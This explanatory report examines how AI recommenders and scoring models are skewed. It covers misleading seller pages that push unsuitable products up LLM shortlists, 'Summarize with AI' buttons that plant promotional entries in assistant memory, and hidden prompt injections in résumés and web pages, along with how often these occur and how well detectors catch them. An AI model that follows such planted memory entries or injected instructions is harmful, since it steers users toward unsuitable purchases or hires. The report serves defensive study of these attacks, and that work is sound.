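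When a buyer asks an AI assistant for a supplier or a product, the assistant usually compiles a shortlist from a web search. A seller's page, like a planted passage in a document store, can affect the answer only if the search finds it, which is more likely if the page describes the product in the terms buyers use. The page's wording can also change how the assistant ranks the product.

Sellers call this generative engine optimization (GEO), by analogy with search engine optimization (SEO). *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) found that the order of products in the search results strongly influences the assistant's recommendations, which puts small businesses that rank low at a disadvantage. Its method changes the text that the search returns. Across 15 product categories, this put the target product first 80.3% of the time and in the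 top five 91.4% of the time. In a list of ten, chance would put a product first 10% of the time. The four models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3, which have all since been superseded.

That result doesn't show whether the products deserved their new positions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested this with 600 requests for products such as office chairs and meeting-transcription software. For each request, they chose three products that were not the best match, often because they failed one of the buyer's requirements. They then rewrote one page from the seller and left everything else the model read unchanged. A misleading page might say that the cheapest plan includes single sign-on when it does not, or simply leave out that limitation. As a control, they also wrote a truthful version in the same format. The table gives the share of cases in which the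 target product reached the top three:

| Model | Original page | Truthful rewrite | Misleading rewrite | Misleading rewrite, model checks evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 3% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6% | 8% | 78% | 39% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12% | 13% | 91% | 73% |

A larger and more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was only slightly more resistant. The target reached its top three in 4.6% of cases with the truthful page and in 72.6% with the misleading pages.

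With Gemma, the top three recommendations included a suitable product in 71% of cases with the truthful page and 68% with the misleading ones. But the first-place product failed at least one firm requirement in 76% of cases with the misleading pages, up from 17% with the truthful one. A buyer who compares all three recommendations might therefore still choose well, but one who takes the first would often get something unsuitable, as would a company whose purchasing software automatically orders the top result.

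Wen and colleagues also traced how the misleading text affected Gemma's answers. When the evidence Gemma cited shifted towards the misleading page, it overlooked the product's flaw in 54% of its answers, compared with 7% otherwise. Gemma placed the product in its top three 93% of the time when it overlooked the flaw, and still did so 59% of the time when it noticed the flaw.

The experiment gave the model the rewritten page directly, so it did not measure how often a real search would find that page. A new page from an unknown seller might never reach the assistant.

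### Promotions in an assistant's memory

Some assistants save facts and preferences between conversations. An advertiser who gets an entry into that memory can influence the assistant's answers in later conversations.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant instructions in AI assistants to get themselves recommended. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct promotional prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Many companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Some prompts also included complete marketing copy for the assistant to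 remember. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools make such buttons easy to add to a website.

The influence lasts because the assistant puts saved entries into its context again later:

answer = M(I + m + q + D)

I stands for the developer's instructions, m for the saved memory, q for the user's question and D for any documents the assistant retrieves. A planted page is in D only when the assistant retrieves it, whereas a planted memory can be in m in every conversation until the user deletes it, even after the company removes the button that planted it. The assistant treats m as the user's own preferences, so it gives the entry more weight than an advertisement. In Microsoft's fictional example, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog, forgets about it, and weeks later follows the assistant's advice to sign a large contract with the company behind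 the blog.

There are no figures on how often anything like that happens. Microsoft counted attempts, but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether anyone's recommendations or purchases changed. It says the effect differed between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The fifty prompts it counted are different texts, each of which could appear on one website or on thousands.

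If an advertiser gets an assistant to save a whole website to its memory as authoritative, the assistant may also treat comments that strangers leave there as reliable, which the advertiser may not have intended.

### Where does marketing end?

Sellers have always tried to get their products recommended, and much of that effort helps buyers. For example, it is good marketing to rewrite a page truthfully so that it answers buyers' questions clearly. In tests by Wen and colleagues, this kind of rewrite raised a product's chance of reaching the top three by at most 2.3 percentage points. The real benefit may be larger, because clear wording can also help a search find the page, an effect they did not test.

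Fake profiles are manipulation even when the product is good, because they misrepresent who is giving the opinion. A false statement about a product's features also misleads human readers, so its author has little basis for blaming the AI.

Pages that contain no false statements are harder to judge. One type of page in the experiment emphasised popularity and awards, which had little to do with what the buyer needed. The researchers classified it as making no unsupported claims and leaving out no limitations. With these pages, the target still reached the top three 73% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Human buyers see such pages every day and know that an award doesn't mean the software has the feature they need. As with the model that ranked job applicants higher for praising themselves, much of the fault lies with the recommender.

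People disagree about how to classify the memory prompts. Microsoft calls them "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compares them to adware, which also stays with the user and promotes brands without clear consent. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, Schneier (2026) describes them as optimization for language models, similar to SEO, and expects it to become big business. A reader of his blog objected that they are more like cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a command to another.

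The reader's comparison seems closer, because SEO changes what a company publishes under its own name, whereas these buttons submit a request in the user's name that the user has probably not read. "We are a leading supplier" is an advertisement on the company's website, but in the assistant's memory it becomes a false record of what the user thinks. A button that openly offered to save the company as a preferred source would be much easier to defend, though presumably fewer people would click it.

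### What countermeasures achieve

Platforms usually look for fake accounts by their behaviour, which works better on old attacks than on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran five detectors on several datasets. The detectors caught between 57% and 92% of the fake accounts from three earlier attacks, but only 26% to 35% of those from a new one. The results for the new attack are odd because the detectors' overall accuracy was at most 40% in every test, so reversing every verdict would have been more accurate. The paper doesn't explain why accuracy was so low.

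Zhang and colleagues set a standard detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine users. It then flagged between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as picking accounts at random would have caught.

Limits on registration are another defense, because they make each fake account more expensive to create. But if an attack needs 0.05% of the user base instead of 1%, an attacker targeting a shop with a million customers needs only 500 fake accounts rather than 10,000. Mao and colleagues point out that even a small number of accounts would still have to get past bot and fraud detection, which their experiment did not include.

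Wen and colleagues tested five changes to the prompt or input of assistants that read web pages. The most effective made the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products. This reduced the rate at which the target appeared in the top three by 18 to 39 percentage points, but the target still appeared far more often than with a truthful page, as the table above shows. A general warning to require clear support for claims reduced the rate by 3 to 15 points. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the pages changed the rate by no more than 3 points in either direction, since most of the misleading pages contained no instructions.

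Asking the model to give reasons and cite its sources was unreliable. It reduced the target's appearances by 15 points on Gemma but increased them slightly on the other two models, and it made the overall ranking worse on all three. Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant for its reasons and references when a recommendation looks suspicious. That may reveal a planted memory, but the altered justifications in the résumé experiments showed that a model can also give a convincing reason for a bad recommendation.

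Microsoft also lists its own protections, including filters for known injection patterns, separation of user instructions from outside content, and a page where users can view and delete saved memories, but it gives no success rates for them. Companies can search their e-mail and chat logs for links that open an assistant with words such as "remember" in the prompt, though an advertiser could use different words. Two readers of Schneier's blog suggested a simpler measure: let the assistant run a prompt from such a link without saving anything from the conversation, so that it doesn't have to judge whether the text is an advertisement. That measure would not stop instructions in a document or e-mail that the user later asks the assistant to read.

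## How do faulty data feeds shift scores when nobody is attacking?

Scores can also change because a payroll company alters its export format or a laboratory replaces a machine. The people who make these changes often don't know that a model uses their data.

Suppose a lender estimates the probability p that an applicant will repay a loan from one input, annual income x in thousands of dollars:

log-odds = −1 + 0.04x, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

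An applicant who earns 60,000 dollars a year has log-odds of 1.4 and a probability of 0.80. If the company that supplies the incomes starts sending monthly figures instead, the same person's income is recorded as 5 thousand dollars a year, the log-odds fall to −0.8 and the probability falls to 0.31. The wrong value looks plausible because it is a valid number in the right column and some applicants do earn 5,000 dollars a year.

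If the lender approves everyone above 0.5, an applicant normally needs an income of 25,000 dollars. While the fault lasts, they need 25,000 dollars a month, or 300,000 a year. Other faults move the same applicant's score by different amounts:

| What goes wrong | Income the model receives | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0.80 |
| The feed sends monthly income | 5 | 0.31 |
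| The income is missing and the software stores zero | 0 | 0.27 |
| The record is out of date and shows an earlier job | 40 | 0.65 |
| The same job appears twice and the software adds the two | 120 | 0.98 |
| The feed sends dollars instead of thousands | 60,000 | 1.00 |

A simple limit on plausible incomes would catch the last fault, but the other values all occur among real applicants.

### The usual faults

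*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) lists 35 types of error and warning sign in tables, grouped as missing, incorrect or redundant data. A wrong unit makes a value incorrect. Many databases store only the number and leave the unit to the documentation, so the table doesn't record a change of unit. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) includes a related fault, a change in what a field means, among the common causes of pipeline failures. For example, "income" might begin to include a partner's earnings while the column keeps its name and format.

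A zero in place of an unknown income is a disguised missing value. Sometimes the substitute is a sensible guess. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the software replaced missing data on oxygen delivery with "room air", meaning no extra oxygen. Staff have little reason to record oxygen equipment that a patient isn't using, so the guess is probably right most of the time. But if the feed lost the oxygen records, patients who needed oxygen would appear healthier in the model's input data, and the sickest patients would be the most affected.

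*A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes two data feed faults at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The hospital was testing a model that predicts autoimmune disease in patients with a positive antibody test. An automatic alert read the test's numerical result and enrolled eligible patients in the study. In December 2023, part of the laboratory machine broke, and an outside laboratory sent the numbers as PDF files, which the alert could not read. In April 2024, the laboratory moved and the test got a new name and identifier, so the alert again found nothing. The first fault affected 305 patients and the second affected 82. A member of the study team read the enrolment report every day, so the team noticed both faults and enrolled the patients by hand from the first day.

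Old data can be harder to spot than missing data. Fraud models often use running counts, such as a card's payments in the last ten minutes, which separate software calculates and stores. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, gives a limit on how old a stored count can be when the model reads it:

age ≤ L + W + d

For one count in the study, events took 15 seconds to reach the software, and the count was recalculated every 10 seconds. If the delay in reading the result is negligible, the count is between 15 and 25 seconds old. It is therefore fresh enough about half the time for a decision that needs a count no more than 20 seconds old, and never for one with a 14-second limit.

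Rajula's simulation shows that a safeguard against old data can do more damage than the old data. The simulated system rejected counts that were too old and used the last acceptable value instead. As the tolerance fell from 52% to 50% of the maximum age, the share of wrong decisions rose from 0.4% to 92%, because the system now rejected every count. A system that waited for fresh data was wrong at most 2.4% of the time, though it sometimes took several seconds longer. The experiment used artificial traffic and a fixed rule instead of a trained model, and on real database software the error rate below the threshold was 35%, so the percentages are a poor guide to error rates at any particular bank.

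### When training and use don't match

A wrong unit does harm only when the data the model receives in use differs from the data it learned from, a mismatch engineers call training-serving skew. If the lender had always used monthly incomes, the training algorithm would have found a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.04, and the applicant with an income of 5 would still get 0.80.

A lender that retrains on the faulty feed can therefore get correct scores again without noticing the fault. But if the supplier then goes back to annual figures, a weight of 0.48 means that anyone who earns more than about 2,100 dollars a year passes the 0.5 threshold. Whoever repairs a feed also has to know which models have adapted to the fault, a problem of tracing and rollback.

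Late records cause a similar mismatch. *USDB* (2026) describes recommendation models at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that improved in tests on stored data but did worse with real users. A main cause was that the training histories differed from those the models received when making predictions. Suppose a person finishes a video at 19:50, but the record arrives at 20:30. A recommendation at 20:00 can't use that video. The next day the database lists the video at 19:50, so a training example for the 20:00 recommendation may include it, and the model learns to rely on information it won't have in use. Filtering by timestamp doesn't help, because the timestamp is correct. The software also has to record which entries had arrived by the time of the prediction.

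One solution is to save the input values the model received and train on those, as the system described in *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) does. This prevents skew, but it also carries feed faults into training. For example, the applicant whose income was entered as 5 may have received a loan from a more generous lender and repaid it. That lender's next model would then learn from a record in which someone with an income of 5,000 dollars was a good borrower.

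Careful preparation doesn't remove every difference between past and live data. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a hospital model whose developers matched the inputs from past records to those from the real-time system, but still found different distributions once the model was running.

### Unity's training data

Unity makes software for building games and sells advertising inside them. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to find players who are likely to be worth more to a game developer than the cost of advertising to them. On an earnings call in May, Unity Software (2022) told investors that two problems had hurt its advertising business since February. A fault in the platform had made Pinpointer less accurate, and part of the training data had lost its value, partly because Unity took in bad data from a large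 customer.

Unity expected the problems to cost it about 110 million dollars that year, roughly 66 million of it in the second quarter. This figure covers one customer's bad data, the platform fault, and the delay of new products while engineers worked on repairs, though people sometimes attribute all of it to the customer's data. An executive told an analyst that the customer's data was one of several incidents that had affected the training data and did not account for the whole impact. Unity did not break down the total by cause.

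Unity first had to rebuild the data, then retrain the models over several rounds. Revenue would return only after that, as advertisers saw better results and raised their spending. One executive estimated that the previous 90 to 180 days of data provide much of the value in this industry. Unity could correct software much faster than it could collect six months of new player behaviour, which would explain why it expected a partial recovery in the third quarter and an almost complete one in the fourth.

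Falling revenue was one of the first signs of trouble. Advertisers spent less because they were getting less for their money, and engineers then traced the decline to the models and data. Unity's shares fell 37%, according to AppleInsider's *Unity Software loses $5 billion in market cap as privacy workaround fails*. That headline connects the loss to Apple's new privacy rules, but Unity's executives denied on the call that Apple's changes had caused the two problems. Investors sued over the company's earlier statements, but a court dismissed the case in March 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, so no trial established what was wrong with the data.

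### Equifax's miscalculated credit attributes

At the credit bureau Equifax, the records were right, but the software calculated the model's inputs from them incorrectly. Credit-scoring models use attributes, which are summaries of a person's credit history, such as the time since the last missed payment.

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates attributes and scores. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), the server then calculated some date-dependent attributes using a fixed date instead of the current one. Suppose a scoring model counts payments missed in the past two years, and a borrower missed one in February 2020. On 20 March 2022, that missed payment should no longer count. If the software measures from a fixed date of 1 January 2022, the missed payment still counts and the score is too low.

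Equifax and the CFPB describe the scale differently:

| | Equifax statement, August 2022 | CFPB order, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the error | 6 April 2022 | 8 April 2022 |
| Scores at least 10 points too low | No figure | More than 600,000 people |
| Change of 25 points or more | Fewer than 300,000 people | 139,000 people, decreases only |

Equifax (2022) also stressed that most scores had not moved and that a changed score does not necessarily change a lending decision. The two figures for large changes are compatible if Equifax counted scores that were too high as well as too low. In that case, up to about 160,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high, and few of them would have had a reason to complain. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have been offered worse credit terms. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings on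 the error.

Equifax also sold some of the wrong attributes to customers, whose own scoring models may then have produced wrong scores. A lender's engineers could have checked their own code for weeks without finding the cause, because the fault was in the feed from Equifax.

A separate coding error in March 2022 duplicated debt-collection entries in 46,400 credit files. Equifax corrected the code by 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, it found another 10,000 duplicates, some possibly dating back to January 2020. The $15 million penalty in the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* covers the two coding errors and long-standing failures in how Equifax handled disputes, so it doesn't measure the cost of the scoring error.

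### Flight records and child benefit

In a recent UK case, incoming data determined whose benefit payments stopped, although no trained model was involved. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. To find people who had moved abroad, it had the Home Office match claimants to flight records. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants and immediately suspended their payments. By April 2026, it had confirmed that 59% of them, about 14,000 people, were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

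The flight data contained bookings as well as actual journeys, so a cancelled holiday could look like a departure. No return was recorded for people who flew out and came back by ferry or train, or for people from Northern Ireland who flew home via Dublin and crossed the land border. HMRC knew of such limitations, so in a 2024 pilot experienced staff first checked tax records for signs of continuing work in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. For the full rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff. It judged the check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension.

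The data also changed unintentionally, from absences in the previous 12 months in the pilot to five years of absences in the rollout. HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that one mother received a letter in October 2025 about a trip to Portugal that her family had booked for October 2023 but cancelled because of illness. The pilot's 12-month window would probably have missed that booking.

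HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October, when more and more claimants phoned, though complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not risen. HMRC then brought back a simplified version of the tax-record check, which automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

The exact effect of moving the check is hard to determine. Even in the pilot, 46% of the matches turned out to be eligible or dropped out at the check. HMRC attributes the higher share in the rollout to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone. The rollout also found many people who should not have been receiving the benefit, and HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million.

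### Broken feed or changed world?

If the average income in the lender's feed falls by a third, the cause may be a recession, or the payroll company may have stopped including bonuses. The input distribution has drifted in both cases, but the right response differs. After a real change, the lender may need to retrain its model, because the old relationship between income and repayment may no longer hold. If the feed is broken, retraining would fit the model to faulty data.

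The surest way to tell a faulty feed from a real change is to compare some of the values with an independent source. If the applicants' payslips still show 60,000 dollars, the feed is wrong. The pattern of the change can also help. Incomes that are all divided by exactly 12 at the same moment, or that change only for applicants whose data come from one supplier, suggest a faulty feed rather than a recession. Statistical checks can detect the change, but often can't identify its cause on their own.

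Abrupt changes in data can also reflect real events. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, a language model had to assign standard diagnosis codes to medical records. It failed to produce codes that had not appeared in its training data, such as the one for a past COVID-19 infection. The incoming records were correct, and the disease was new. Rejecting every unfamiliar code as a data error would have made matters worse.

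Medical researchers distinguish between the two causes when they measure how a model performs in use. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), a study of a model that predicts hospital infections, uses "temporal shift" for changes in patients and clinical practice, and "infrastructure shift" for differences in how software extracts and prepares the data. Some events involve both. When Vanderbilt's laboratory introduced its new testing system, the test's name changed, which was a feed problem. Barnado and colleagues warn that new equipment can also move the cut-off for a positive result, so the same patient could get a different result even if every record reached the model correctly.

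### Feedback loops without an attacker

A temporary fault can have a lasting effect if the wrong scores determine which labels the company collects. For example, a lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Suppose a feed renames the job category "self-employed", and the model gives everyone under the new name a score of 0.31, although 80% of them would repay. The lender rejects them all. A year later, the lender has no repayment records for the new category, so retraining can't correct the score. If the model had scored them too high, the lender would have made the loans, some borrowers would have defaulted, and retraining on those defaults would have lowered the score.

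With the invoice feature, by contrast, errors go unnoticed in the invoices it pays. In both systems, errors last longest when they lead to the outcome nobody follows up.

The lender can catch the mistake by approving a few applicants regardless of their score. If it gets 1,000 applications a month in the renamed category and approves a random 2% of them, it makes 20 loans. The model predicts that about six borrowers will repay, but about 16 do, which is a large enough difference to reveal the mistake. The drawback is that the lender makes some bad loans.

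A model's predictions can skew its later training data even when the labels are accurate. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, a system that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different machines and uses the predictions to place them. Each night, a new model is trained on data from the last 30 days, about 750,000 job attempts, including each job's measured speed. If LEAP overestimates the speed of a type of machine, it will send jobs there and the new measurements will reveal the error. If it underestimates the speed, few jobs may go there, and the older measurements that could have corrected the error drop out of the training data after 30 days.

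Labels can also be wrong because of how an organisation closes its cases. HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not answer its letters. Some had presumably moved abroad, but others may have missed the letter or given up on the form. For travellers to most of Europe, the letter containing the form was 14 pages long and had more than 70 questions. A model trained on such outcomes would learn to treat people who don't reply as ineligible, and might then select more people who find it hard to reply.

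### How mistakes differ from attacks

Mistakes can change far more scores than an attacker would want to. One code change at Equifax lowered more than 600,000 scores by at least 10 points, whereas someone who wants a single loan approved has good reason to leave other scores alone.

Large mistakes aren't always easy to see. The errors at Equifax and HMRC each lasted for weeks, though nobody hid them. Vanderbilt's team caught much smaller faults on the first day because someone was reading the output. Whether anyone notices an error also depends on its direction. People whose benefits stop will call, but an applicant who gets a loan too easily won't, and the lender may learn of the error only when borrowers default.

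Accidental errors can also concentrate on one group, so targeting is a less reliable sign of an attack than it seems. *CURED* (2026), a demonstration tool for errors in tables, separates errors that are independent of the data from those that depend on another column or on the value itself. If a connection fails at random moments, the missing incomes are spread evenly. If the payroll feed has no records for self-employed people, the gaps depend on the job column. If high earners prefer not to state their income, the gaps depend on the income itself. The flight data were especially unreliable for people in Northern Ireland because of the land border, although nobody had singled them out.

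An attacker can also exploit an existing fault. Suppose a fraud model uses the number of payments a customer has disputed, and the software stores a missing number as zero. A new customer whose history failed to load then looks like one who has never disputed a payment. A fraudster who discovers this only has to keep the history from loading, for example by misspelling a name, and the log will show an ordinary missing value.

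## How common is deliberate manipulation, and how well is it detected?

A fraudster whose only trace is a missing value in a log is almost impossible to count. Hidden text is easier to count because it stays in the document, so most of the evidence on how common manipulation is comes from résumés and web pages. The damage depends on three rates:

changed decisions = N × a × c × d

The number of business decisions changed by manipulation depends on the number of items and three rates: the share of items that contain an attempt, the share of attempts that change the model's output, and the share of those changes that also change the decision. With invented rates of 1%, 40% and 20%, 10,000 résumés would contain 100 attempts, of which 40 would change the model's output and eight would also change a decision. Large counts from real data measure only the first rate, and experiments such as those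 of Baxi and colleagues on ranked résumés measure the second. There is little more than anecdotal evidence for the third.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

The largest count of hidden text in résumés uses data from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 83,277 résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs and 113,405 from the applicant-tracking systems of several employers. Their software flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1% (1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second).

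Data injection, such as a concealed list of skills, made up 90.5% of the cases in the first set and 95.7% in the second. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of all those examined, contained instructions to the model. Most of those instructions combined several known tricks, and none used the machine-optimised strings of odd characters that researchers often study.

Hidden skills lists were the most common form of data injection. Mu and colleagues found that keywords were usually the weakest of the four attacks they tested, so applicants seem to prefer a method that has little effect on a language model. But language models are often only part of the screening. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education and match those against the job's requirements. A hidden skill can pass through that step, but an instruction to hire the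 applicant probably gets lost.

Applicants were already hiding keywords before employers screened résumés with language models. In the tracking-system data, the rate of hidden injections stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from July 2019, when the data begin, until the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to publicity about prompt injection and the fall to applicants' fear of getting caught, but they tested neither explanation. Publicity about prompt injection can't fully explain the rise, since only about 45 résumés in the whole series contained instructions to chatbots.

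The study's abstract mentions a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits 2024 better than 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. Over those months, the rate in the job-matching data fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Both can be true only if the number of résumés passing through the product grew about tenfold. In that case, hireEZ received many more manipulated résumés, but the average applicant had become less likely to submit one.

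### Two ways to find text that people can't see

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now uses both. One of them, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, first applies layout rules that flag text smaller than 4 points, text almost the same colour as its background, and areas of the page that contain text but hardly any visible ink. About 2% of résumés have such text. A language model then reads only the flagged excerpts and classifies each one as attempted manipulation or an accident.

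The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer compares images of every page, which show what a recruiter would see, with the full text that software extracts from the file. A model that can read both looks for words that appear only in the text and judges whether someone hid them on purpose.

Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés from the job-matching product. The researchers then checked samples by hand:

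| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real injections among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Layout detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Comparison detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be calculated from the table. The layout detector flagged 793 résumés, and about 683 of those flags (517 + 0.6 × 276) were correct, for a precision of 86.1%. The comparison detector flagged 602, of which about 558 were correct, or 92.7%. The layout detector's false alarms included decorative text and fragments of watermarks. The comparison detector sometimes reported plainly visible words as hidden.

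The layout detector's precision of 86.1% is good enough for counting injections but risky as a basis for rejecting people. About one in seven of the applicants it flags has done nothing wrong, and some recruiters reject anyone whose résumé contains hidden text. Requiring both detectors to agree would remove most of these errors, but it would also miss about 166 of the real injections that the layout detector found. The comparison detector costs about 1.3 cents per résumé, so checking only the 793 flagged résumés would cost about 11 dollars, compared with more than 800 dollars for all 62,029.

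### Why a high detection rate can be useless

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden injections. One detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100, but only 0.9% of the résumés it flagged contained injections. This implies that it flagged about 9,700 résumés (87 / 0.009), so a recruiter would have to read almost all of the 10,000 to find the 87. If résumés were picked at random, 1% would contain injections, so DataSentinel did slightly worse than chance.

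Even a much better detector would struggle when injections are this rare. If π is the share of résumés with an injection, r is the recall and f is the share of clean résumés that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If 1% of 10,000 résumés contained injections, a detector that caught 87% of injections and wrongly flagged 5% of clean résumés would find 87 injections and flag 495 clean résumés, so 15% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. The layout detector's false alarm rate was about 0.2%.

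The other two general detectors missed nearly all of the injections. PromptArmor flagged about 12 résumés and was right about seven, while PromptGuard flagged about 11 and was right about five. Both look for instructions, and if the test sample resembled the job-matching data as a whole, only nine or ten of the 100 injections contained any. Their recall of 7% and 5% may therefore be fairly close to the best an instruction detector could achieve on this sample.

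A detector that reads only the text of a job application can do little to catch hidden keywords. A hidden list of programming tools contains the same words as a visible one, and many honest applicants include such a list. The only difference is that the recruiter can't see the hidden list, and that information is lost when software converts the page to plain text.

The test also favored the two new detectors, because both had already found all 100 of its injections. It can show that the general detectors miss these injections, but not which ones the new detectors miss.

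### How many injections did both detectors miss?

Zhang and colleagues describe their 1% as a conservative lower bound, partly because the hand check of 100 "clean" résumés found no hidden injections. That check is weaker than it looks. If a share m of the clean pile contained injections, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰

This is still 5% when m is about 3%. The check therefore can't rule out that the detectors missed injections in up to about 3% of the 61,151 résumés, or some 1,800. The two detectors together found only about 724 real injections in this group, so the missed ones could outnumber them by more than two to one. The true injection rate for these résumés could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 4%. Checking about 250 résumés marked clean without finding an injection would have been enough to show that the detectors had found more than they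 missed.

The overlap between the detectors in the table suggests a much lower number, only about 13 injections missed by both, if each detector's misses were independent of the other's. They aren't, because both detectors used GPT-5 to judge whether hidden text was deliberate, and both worked from the file's text layer. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) mentions a candidate who hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo. Neither detector checks that data, and the hand check, which compared the extracted text with the visible page, would probably have missed the code too.

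False alarms, however, inflate the estimate. If the layout detector's precision was the same in both sets, about 1,750 of its 2,030 flags were real, or 0.9% of all the résumés. "About 1%" is still a fair summary of what the software found, but it isn't strictly a lower bound.

Applicants are also not responsible for every real injection. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text. According to Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, Max Leaming of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup suspects that recruiters or résumé-sending services sometimes add hidden text. Both groups have a motive, because recruiters often earn money when a candidate gets the job.

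### Why other estimates range from 1% to 41%

Other companies have published very different figures:

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| hireEZ data, 2019–2025 | Résumés flagged for hidden injections | 1% |
| Greenhouse, first half of 2025 | Résumés that contained a trick | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, 2025 | Résumés scanned by its AI system that contained hidden text | about 10% |
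| Greenhouse survey, 2025 | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |

ManpowerGroup's 10% applies to one new system. Leaming told Dodds that the rate for all the company's résumés was probably a "single digit percentage". ManpowerGroup also counts hidden text, which is a broader category than injection. In the hireEZ data, about half of the résumés with suspicious text were harmless. That would explain a twofold difference in rates, but not a tenfold one.

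The 41% figure comes from a survey of 1,200 people reported in Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025). Greenhouse sells hiring software, and its systems found tricks in only 1% of résumés. The survey counted people who had ever hidden text, not individual résumés, so the two figures would agree if each of these people hid text in about one of every 41 applications. Some respondents may also have thought the question included ordinary tailoring of keywords, or the software may miss most of the tricks. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

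In the same survey, 22% of hiring managers said they had caught a hidden injection. That is consistent with only 1% of résumés containing one. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 25 randomly chosen résumés contains an injection is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, and most hiring managers see far more than 25.

Only scattered cases are known in academic publishing. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts on a preprint site with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The search relied on known phrases, so it could find only manuscripts that used them. It found no examples in published papers, but authors can delete the text after review.

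### Injections on the public web

Embedded AI features that check suppliers, compare products or look up applicants online can encounter prompt injections on web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They reviewed all 27,860 matches, some of them in groups. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

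Even that number overstates how many people are involved, because the pages belong to only 285 hosts, and one site can repeat a text on thousands of pages. Many of the injections also aren't new, since 66% of the available archived copies from a year earlier already contained them.

Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two other search services, for a total of 15,387, and sorted them by purpose. Some had more than one:

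| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Forbid it to reuse personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Only the 1,521 reputation cases resemble manipulation of scores and recommendations, and 48 of them promoted a job candidate. Many of the cases outside this group come from website owners who don't want AI systems to use their pages.

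But the search looked for phrases that give orders, so it would miss the web's equivalent of a hidden skills list. Most of the misleading product pages in the experiments of Wen and colleagues contained no such phrases. If data injection dominates on the web as it does in résumés, these counts miss most cases of manipulation.

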